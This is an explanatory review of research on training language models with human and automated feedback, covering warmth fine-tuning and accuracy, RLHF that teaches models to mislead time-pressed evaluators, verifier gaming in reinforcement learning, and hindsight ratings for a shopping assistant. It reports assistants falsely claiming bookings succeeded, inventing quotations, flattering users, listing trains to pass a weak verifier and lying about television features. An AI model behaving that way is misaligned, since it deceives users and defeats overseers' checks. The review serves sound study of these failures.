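Williams and colleagues found that the usual remedies helped less than they had expected. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the original and the trained model, and none at all when only 2% of users rewarded harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. With this filtering,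 the assistant in the booking conversations stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

These experiments show what such training can produce but don't measure how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems and wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users gave ratings. They acknowledge that the setup for advice about harmful choices is unrealistic. Real users also give ratings much less often, so a company would need many conversations to collect enough from 2% of its users, unless those users click more often than others. Still, the results for therapy conversations depend only on the modest assumption that a few people will approve of bad advice when it is what they want to hear.

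### When a thumbs-down marks a real failure

This criticism of reaction buttons may be too harsh. People who click thumbs-down usually have a reason, such as an invented reference or code that doesn't run. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, users who gave more thumbs-downs were less likely to return. An assistant that learned from its thumbs-downs should make fewer mistakes.

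A thumbs-down is probably a reliable sign of failure, with some exceptions. Meta's reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals because users seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns them down, and people angry about a refusal presumably click thumbs-down as well. But even reliable thumbs-downs can miss most failures. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and users click thumbs-down on 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Three-quarters of the thumbs-downs then mark wrong answers, but only 15% of the wrong answers get one. The other 170 look the same in the data as the 790 right answers with no thumbs-down.

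The effect of a thumbs-down also depends on what the assistant can do to avoid it. In Williams and colleagues' booking conversations, the booking tool had failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant couldn't repair the tool, and users couldn't see the failed attempt. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip or to carry on as if nothing had happened. Although the complaints were accurate, training on them led the assistant to hide failures, as in Lang and colleagues' software example. If it could have fixed the booking, it might have learned to do so from the same complaints, at least if fixing the problem was as easy to learn as hiding it.

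A company can get more from a complaint by checking it before using it, and OpenAI now does something like this with factual errors. When it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it tested the model on requests where users had reported a factual error in an earlier answer. Individual claims in the new answers were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and whole answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

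OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two measures for these conversations: whether the new model repeats the particular error the user reported, and whether its answer contains any factual error. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. The second measure is especially useful because it can catch errors that the user missed. The user's complaint is used only to select the conversation, so a model can't improve its score by being more pleasant to that user.

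The selection still depends on what people notice. A false claim that nobody questions will not put a conversation into the test, and an assertive tone may make such claims harder to notice, as it did for the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study. A company could find some of these missed claims by also checking a random sample of conversations that received a thumbs-up or no complaint.

A company that uses complaints as a test can also train on them. An OpenAI help page says that users who have opted out of training can still rate a reply, but that if they do, the entire conversation may be used for training. The full conversation is much more useful than the click because someone can read what the user asked for and check whether the answer was right.

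## Training for warmth alone and its effect on accuracy

Meta's chatbot became brighter in tone and scored lower for helpfulness, and the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering, but both companies changed more than the tone. A company that trains on friendliness scores needs to know whether training for warmth alone neglects the outcome, leaving accuracy unchanged, or damages it by making the assistant give more wrong answers.

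*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compares five language models with versions trained to be warmer. The study used no ratings, so raters' poor judgment of facts could not have caused any change in accuracy.

### Rewriting answers to be warmer

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and reassurance, while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. Then they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, on Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The number before "b" is the model's size in billions of parameters. After the models had gone through the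 examples twice, human raters found their answers warmer than before.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and on 125 prompts that invite the model to promote disinformation. GPT-4o marked the models' free-text answers, and human annotators checked a sample. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm models had higher error rates on every task, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA to 8.6 on MedQA.

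The researchers also made versions of the questions with added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling or stated a wrong answer as a belief. In their example, a user who feels down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
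| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 points for plain questions. Even so, 7.4 points is a lot for a change of tone.

Sycophancy accounts for only part of the accuracy loss. In the analysis of false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the original models' even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, and so gave them nothing to agree with. Stating a false belief widened the gap by roughly four points.

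### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at everything, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the warm models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The larger models had probably kept their knowledge but used it less reliably when answering in their own words. A company that ran only these standard tests would have missed that drop in reliability.

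The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

For the most important control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Compared with the original models, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, significantly so in 79% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that the conversations and the training method were not enough to cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because its cold training was unstable and the researchers had to use a gentler setting. The group's earlier version,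 more confidently titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had this control for only two models.

Finally, the researchers told the same three original models to be warm, without training them, so fine-tuning couldn't explain any drop in accuracy. Accuracy again tended to fall, though by less and not on every task. The largest falls were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when users stated false beliefs.

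### The same conversations without the warmth

This argument is incomplete because the cold style's direct, concise answers may themselves be more accurate, which could hide harm done by the training. A better comparison is a model trained on the same conversations in their original tone.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from replies rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The table gives the average share of correct answers on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, calculated from the published scores.

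| Model | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| Average | 65.7% | 59.3% | 59.8% |

Both kinds of training lowered accuracy by about six points, and on average the warm tone did not add to the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, varied conversations and tests made up of single factual questions. If they are right, researchers who left out this control would attribute to warmth a loss that training in any tone would have caused.

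This seriously challenges Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't refute their results. Small models may lose more from fine-tuning, and Llama-8b was the only model in the earlier study that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues' models were also trained on about five times as many examples. Their versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice, a format in which Ibrahim and colleagues' larger warm models had shown no loss either. Shi and colleagues could hardly have detected an increase in sycophancy, because their Llama model already sided with the user on 96% of the questions designed to measure it.

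Both studies could be right. Heavy training on ill-matched conversations may harm a small model whatever the tone, while lighter training may harm a large model only if the tone is warm. To test this, researchers would have to train the larger models on the original replies and then have them answer freely, including when users are sad or mistaken.

### Why warmth and agreement might go together

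Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why a warm style could lead to errors. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so warmth and agreement occur together in the human text that models learn from. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Either way, the model would already associate warmth with agreement, so training on one would strengthen the other.

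There is some evidence that warmth and sycophancy are linked inside a model. Researchers can "steer" a model by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes, say, warm answers from cold ones, then adding or subtracting that pattern as the model runs. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, did this with Llama 2, an older model. When they steered it away from sycophancy, it chose sycophantic answers 46% of the time instead of 85%, but it also chose warm answers less often, down from 61.5% to 26.5%. When they steered towards warmth at the same time, using a method that separates the two patterns, warmth recovered to about 43% and sycophancy stayed near 50%, so the patterns overlap only partly.

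Steering towards warmth alone did not produce the reverse effect. Sycophancy stayed at about 85%, but warmth rose by only 4.5 points, and sycophancy was already too high to increase much. The association also varies between models. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth (2026)*, 13 models played characters who were more or less agreeable. Nine were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters, but one showed a moderate relationship in the opposite direction.

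### Attempts to get warmth without the loss

If the training examples are the problem, better examples should help. Shi and colleagues made a smaller set of 4,803 examples, all with warm replies, from material similar to their tests. This time accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed by no more than three points in any model. But empathy scores for the models' replies to mental-health questions improved much less than after the first training. On a five-point scale, Llama's score rose by 0.14 instead of 0.81, and Qwen3's fell by 0.39. Accuracy may have held up partly because the training changed the models' manner less.

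The same training also made models less honest under pressure. Shi and colleagues measured this by asking models to argue for false claims and checking whether the answers contradicted what the models otherwise treated as true. Scores fell by 9 to 23 points. Models trained on the same requests, but with a warm tone only for emotional support and a direct, firm or professional one elsewhere, scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm models. Tone therefore did affect honesty scores, even with well-matched examples.

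Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that ordinary warmth training weakened some small models' refusals of harmful requests, an effect Ibrahim and colleagues had not seen. Training instead on examples of disagreeable users receiving warm, calming replies preserved both warmth and refusals, with a modest loss of general knowledge.

Instructions can also help, at least with current models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models over five messages, for example by insisting on a false claim or seeking praise. A language model judged each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for whether the assistant properly acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy,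 and GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%.

Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced these figures to 7.4% and 3.1%, but made the models colder. Gemini's failures to respond properly to the person rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third set of instructions, which asked for firmness about facts and measured warmth, produced sycophancy rates of 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for Astra, and neither model was colder than at the start. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere. Still, the models could become less sycophantic without becoming cold, although they were least sycophantic when the instructions didn't ask for warmth.

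### What this means for a form about manner

If warmth and accuracy are independent, training on a form that scores only manner will not push accuracy up or down, and the company can keep the form and train for accuracy by other means. If warmth reduces accuracy, training on the same form will make the assistant less accurate, and the company will have to reward accuracy just to keep it at its original level.

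A form that only slightly rewards correctness would do little to prevent this. In the first section's example, raters' choices gave a warm answer 1.10 more reward than a curt one, and a correct answer 0.20 more than an incorrect one. If becoming warm makes an additional 7.4% of answers wrong, the assistant gains 1.10 and loses an average of 0.074 × 0.20, or about 0.015. The gain is more than 70 times the loss. To balance them, a correct answer would have to earn about 15 more than an incorrect one, which under the formula would require raters who practically never choose the wrong answer. An assistant that became warm without losing accuracy would score highest, but only by that same average of 0.015, so training would barely favor this outcome.

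The warm rewriting experiments trained models by imitation, so none of them tested a reward for warmth. Shi and colleagues came closer in a preliminary test, in which a language model scored replies mainly for empathy and a small Qwen model was trained on the scores. The scoring model also gave some weight to accuracy, but had no correct answers to check against. Empathy in replies to mental-health questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Accuracy fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA, didn't change on TruthfulQA or school mathematics, and rose by two points on MedQA. This was a single training run, and TriviaQA required an exact match, so a correct but wordy answer could be marked wrong. The test is weak evidence that an empathy reward harms factual recall, and fairly good evidence that it doesn't have to reduce accuracy on every task.

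A company can test accuracy on its own schedule if the feedback form merely leaves it out. But if training on the form may reduce accuracy, the company should compare the assistant's accuracy before and after each round of training for manner. Those tests should use free-form answers and include users who are upset or mistaken, because Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest losses in those cases.

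### Accurate answers that do not help

All of these tests have answer keys or fixed rules, and answering a test question correctly isn't the same as solving a problem. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of someone who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that tells them to take their time and lean on friends contains no false statement, but it leaves out that they should apply for unemployment benefit today because the claim takes weeks to process.

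To measure this, Ariel and Laban had raters ignore every purely supportive sentence in a reply and judge whether the rest was still an adequate answer. They used 130 situations in which a fact conflicted with what the user wanted, half of them with a distressed user. Llama 3 8B failed in 37.7% of the situations and GPT-4o in 17.0%. GPT-5.4 and several other recent models never failed, so they had evidently learned to be kind while still answering the user.

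Some models made the opposite mistake, giving unrequested practical advice when users wanted only sympathy. DeepSeek-V3 did this in 22.9% of such cases, although it never failed in the other situations. A warm reply was the outcome those users wanted, and a test of factual accuracy would not have detected the failure. The deletion test also doesn't establish that the advice is right, or that the person who lost their job received the benefit.

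## Evaluators with little time: rewarding approval or correctness

Researchers can compare an impression-based reward with an outcome-based one by training the same model on each, giving both versions the same tasks and having people judge the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this using tasks with known right answers, so they could also check whether the judges were right.

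They distinguish three rewards:

- *True correctness* is whether the answer is right, according to experts with unlimited time or a full set of tests.
- *Human judgment* is whether one evaluator with a deadline thinks the answer is right, which makes it a measure of perceived outcome.
- The *training reward* is an automatic substitute for human judgment, because paying people to judge every practice answer would cost too much.

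The model learns only from the training reward, so if that reward shares the evaluators' weaknesses, training can raise approval without making more answers correct.

### The tasks and the evaluators

For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY collection and averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. For the programming task, it wrote Python programs for difficult problems from the APPS collection. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program was correct only if it passed all of them.

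Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, both with 7 billion parameters. They tried two reward models for reading, a "general" one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a "task-specific" one trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading passages.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically ran two or three simple tests on each program, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59. Those verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 and with true correctness at only 0.49.

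The evaluators for the reading task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer, far too little to read the whole passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

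Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for any other. For programs, they earned between $1 for a confident mistake and $9 for a confident correct verdict. Someone with no idea could expect $5 from claiming certainty but only $2 from answering "unsure", so the confidence ratings are unreliable, as Wen and colleagues warn. But evaluators earned the same for correctly rejecting a program as for correctly approving one, so the pay gave them no reason to be lenient.

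### Higher approval without more correct answers

The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions for each task. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rate below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
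| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The first two columns also show roughly how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Approving another wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving another right one raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If correctness stayed the same, the increase in approvals of wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the two increases. In programming, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 = 14.35 points, essentially the whole gain in approval. With the task-specific reading reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points, while approvals of right ones fell by 4.8.

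Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, which also rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

The starting model often argued badly for a wrong answer. It might defend one choice and then switch to the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its invented quotations and statistics were more believable, and its logical mistakes were harder to spot.

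The trained model's wrong programs had fewer of the obvious bugs that evaluators look for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed all the tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

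### Rewarding correctness on the same tasks

In an experiment described in an appendix, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. The reading model earned a reward only for the right choice, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than with the original rewards.

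In the reading task, the reward depended only on the choice of answer, so training did not improve the arguments. Evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

A company that compared these models by approval alone would prefer the ones that had learned to persuade. Evaluators rejected about 70% of the wrong programs before the models were trained and 52% afterwards, so a check done only at the start would have overstated how well evaluators could catch errors later. Developers who read a few answers themselves may be fooled in the same way.

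The correctness reward also has a drawback when people need to check an answer before relying on it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to judge for people with little time. When they rewarded correct solutions that also convinced a smaller model trained to spot errors, people judged the solutions more accurately, but the model solved fewer problems than with the correctness reward alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to make its solutions easier to check. The early results are promising, but nobody has yet measured the benefit with human readers.

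### Limits and a published criticism

Wen and colleagues tested small models on two kinds of task and gave evaluators short deadlines. People with an hour for each answer would presumably catch more mistakes, although many users spend less than three minutes on an answer. The programming reward was also a very weak automatic check of the result rather than an impression, so the programming experiment compares a weak test with a strong one as much as it compares approval with correctness.

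ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a more serious problem with the reading task, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found in the experiment's code. The reward models never received the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

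The critics reproduced the original pattern with the general reward and automatic scoring. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from near 50%, the level expected from guessing, to about 70%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference.

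Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies also have to shorten texts during training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. A reader on the forum objects that the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and that other researchers have cited it as such.

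Withholding the passage from the reward model is a fair way to imitate hurried raters, but it is harder to defend withholding most of it from the model being trained, because a model that cannot find the right answer can learn little except how to argue. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though they do show what can happen when a model is rewarded for answering questions it lacks the information to answer.

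The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. Their results show that training on preferences can improve accuracy when the information is available, but they do not show whether the remaining wrong answers become more convincing. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong its effect is in practice.

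### Training on verifiable rewards

Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness only in a side experiment, but doing so is now a standard way to train models in mathematics and programming, known as *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A program called a verifier compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code on a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and report that most open reasoning models rely on this method.

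The Chinese company DeepSeek helped to popularise it with a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm gave each answer an advantage, A, based on how its reward r compared with the others:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

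DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

The finished model, R1, also learned from readable examples and from a reward model for helpfulness. It scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero. On Arena-Hard, which tests whose answers a judge prefers, R1 scored 92.3 and R1-Zero scored 53.6. Some of this gain reflects broader ability, since R1 also did much better in programming contests. But two models with nearly equal results in mathematics could evidently differ greatly in how much a judge liked their answers. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because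 it had found longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Gaming a weak test

Verifiers can also accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. In 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a solution that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error in the rewards matters more than how often it happens. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and to 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A model can't learn to exploit errors that occur at random. In another study, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier.

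*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case in logic puzzles. The model receives descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple verifier checks only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing each eastbound train by name instead of finding a rule.

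Some models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, took this shortcut, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 at high. These models differ in many ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. The second verifier also tested each rule on the same puzzle with the trains renamed, so a rule that only listed trains by name would fail. The copy trained with the simpler verifier took the shortcut more and more often, while the other copy hardly used it. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a better test can remove the incentive to take the shortcut.

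Weak tests don't always do such damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on simple programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred additional ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the programs they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the original tests was only 0.2 points worse than the one trained with the additional tests. It seemed to be getting rewarded for mistakes it already made, rather than learning new ways to exploit the tests. Zhang cautions that larger models or longer training could change the result.

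Zhang's models improved with only three tests per task, while Wen and colleagues' programming model did not improve with two. This is probably because Zhang's tasks were simple, so a program that passed three tests had usually solved the problem. Wen and colleagues used the two easiest tests for much harder problems, and a program could pass both without being close to a solution. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether this kind of training mostly works despite faulty verifiers or mostly makes models game them more.

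### Requests that have no test

A verifiable reward requires a check that a program can run quickly, many thousands of times. School mathematics comes with answer keys and programming problems often come with tests, but a condolence letter has neither. DeepSeek gives writing as an example of a task where a dependable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, it relied on examples prepared with human help and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

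Most everyday requests are more like the letter than the mathematics problem. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed conversations from the WildChat collection and found that 33% were about writing, 20% sought information, 17% were self-expression and 15% asked for practical guidance. Technical help, the category most likely to come with tests, made up 9%. The sample isn't representative of all users, and some requests for information have a definite answer.

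Developers can use another language model as the judge, but this has many of the same problems as human approval. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Judges can also become less reliable as training continues. When a weak judge scored medical answers against a rubric, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% of the requests, so the rubric had left out something that mattered.

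## Ratings given before and after the user sees the result

Many requests that no program can check still have a result that the user eventually sees, such as whether a television has the right features or a hotel booking exists. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had too little time to judge well, but more time wouldn't help a rater whose television hasn't arrived yet. A company could instead ask for the rating after the user has seen the result. Researchers have begun to test how much this changes the ratings and an assistant trained on them.

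### A shop assistant trained on two kinds of rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained AI advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks about three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant can see the full list of features, though some are marked as not specified. The customer can learn about them only by asking the assistant. The assistant therefore had the information it needed to answer honestly, which Wen and colleagues' reading model mostly lacked.

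A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the assistant, chose a product or nothing, and then judged which of two visits had been better. In one version of the training, it judged the visits on the conversation alone. In the other, it first received information about how the purchase had turned out. Llama also simulated these outcomes. Each version trained the assistant on 10,000 comparisons.

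To measure results separately from ratings, Liang and colleagues gave each visit a utility:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- −1 if the customer bought a product that failed the requirement;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $400 and the customer buys another 8K model for $500, the utility is 400 / 500 = 0.8. If the customer pays $500 for a television without 8K, the utility is −1, even if the conversation was pleasant. Buying nothing is better than buying the wrong television, so truthfully telling the customer that none of the options has 8K can be the most useful answer.

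### Foresight and hindsight value

A customer who rates the assistant at the end of the chat has to predict how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the result of this prediction the *foresight value*. Let s be one possible state of the world, such as "television A has 8K", and let U(s) be the utility the customer would get in that state, given what they now intend to do. If b(s) is the probability the customer gives to s after talking to the assistant, then

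Foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s),

where the sum covers all the possible states. The *hindsight value* replaces the customer's belief with a simulator's belief, w(s):

Hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s).

The assistant's words can affect b, because the customer's beliefs come largely from the conversation, but not w, provided the simulator doesn't use the conversation to determine what the customer has bought. The customer's beliefs then affect the hindsight value only through the customer's actions.

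In an invented example, none of the three televisions has 8K, but the assistant claims that television A does. The customer is 90% convinced and decides to buy it. Buying A would have a utility of 1 if it had 8K and were the cheapest suitable model, but the true utility is −1. With the customer's 90% confidence, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer would have led the customer to buy nothing, for a utility of 0. A rater who relies on foresight therefore prefers the false claim to the honest answer (0.8 to 0), while one who has seen the television prefers the honest answer (0 to −1).

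### What each kind of training produced

When Liang and colleagues trained an assistant on ratings given at the end of the chat, its ratings rose during training but the customers' utility fell. When they trained it on hindsight ratings, given after a simulated outcome, both rose. In one example, the assistant trained on end-of-chat ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The one trained on hindsight ratings correctly answered that none of the options had it.

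The table gives the final results for an assistant based on Llama 2. Liang and colleagues rescaled the satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1, the same range as the utility. They tried both standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

| Training method | When the rating was given | Average rating | Average utility |
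|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | End of the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Standard RLHF | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | End of the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers bought something that failed their requirement, because no visit can score below −1 and only visits that end in an unsuitable purchase can score below 0. On average, the customers would have been better off buying nothing. Yet they gave ratings close to the maximum, and a company that looked only at satisfaction scores would have chosen this assistant over all the others in the table.

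Immediate ratings did more harm with standard RLHF than with DPO, probably because an assistant in standard RLHF keeps trying new answers, which gives it more chances to find claims that please customers, while DPO learns only from answers already in the data. The restaurant and course advisers, which used Llama 3, showed the same general pattern as the shop assistant.

The shop training also affected answers that had nothing to do with shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented information in an answer. On its question-answering part, Llama 3 was right 57% of the time before the shop training, 50% after training on immediate ratings (the same as guessing) and 58% after training on hindsight ratings. On another set of tests, TrustLLM, average accuracy on tasks involving invented information was 44% before training, 43% with immediate ratings and 50% with hindsight ratings.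 Most of these changes are modest, but they suggest that a company can't assume a habit of overselling products will affect only conversations about shopping.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), later work from the same group, examines more broadly how language models come to disregard the truth. The shop illustrates a simple reason they might. When customers give ratings immediately, a false claim they believe gets as high a rating as a true one.

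### Two hundred real participants

A simulated customer may be easier to fool than a person, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each had a shopping requirement and could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision. Half got replies from a Llama 3 assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half from one trained on hindsight ratings. They rated the assistant after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

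| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically the same, so a survey at the end of the chat would have shown no reason to prefer either assistant. After delivery, a survey would have shown a gap of more than a point on a five-point scale. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings also did not correlate significantly with the utility they got. They did for the other assistant, presumably because customers who receive accurate information can predict how satisfied they will be.

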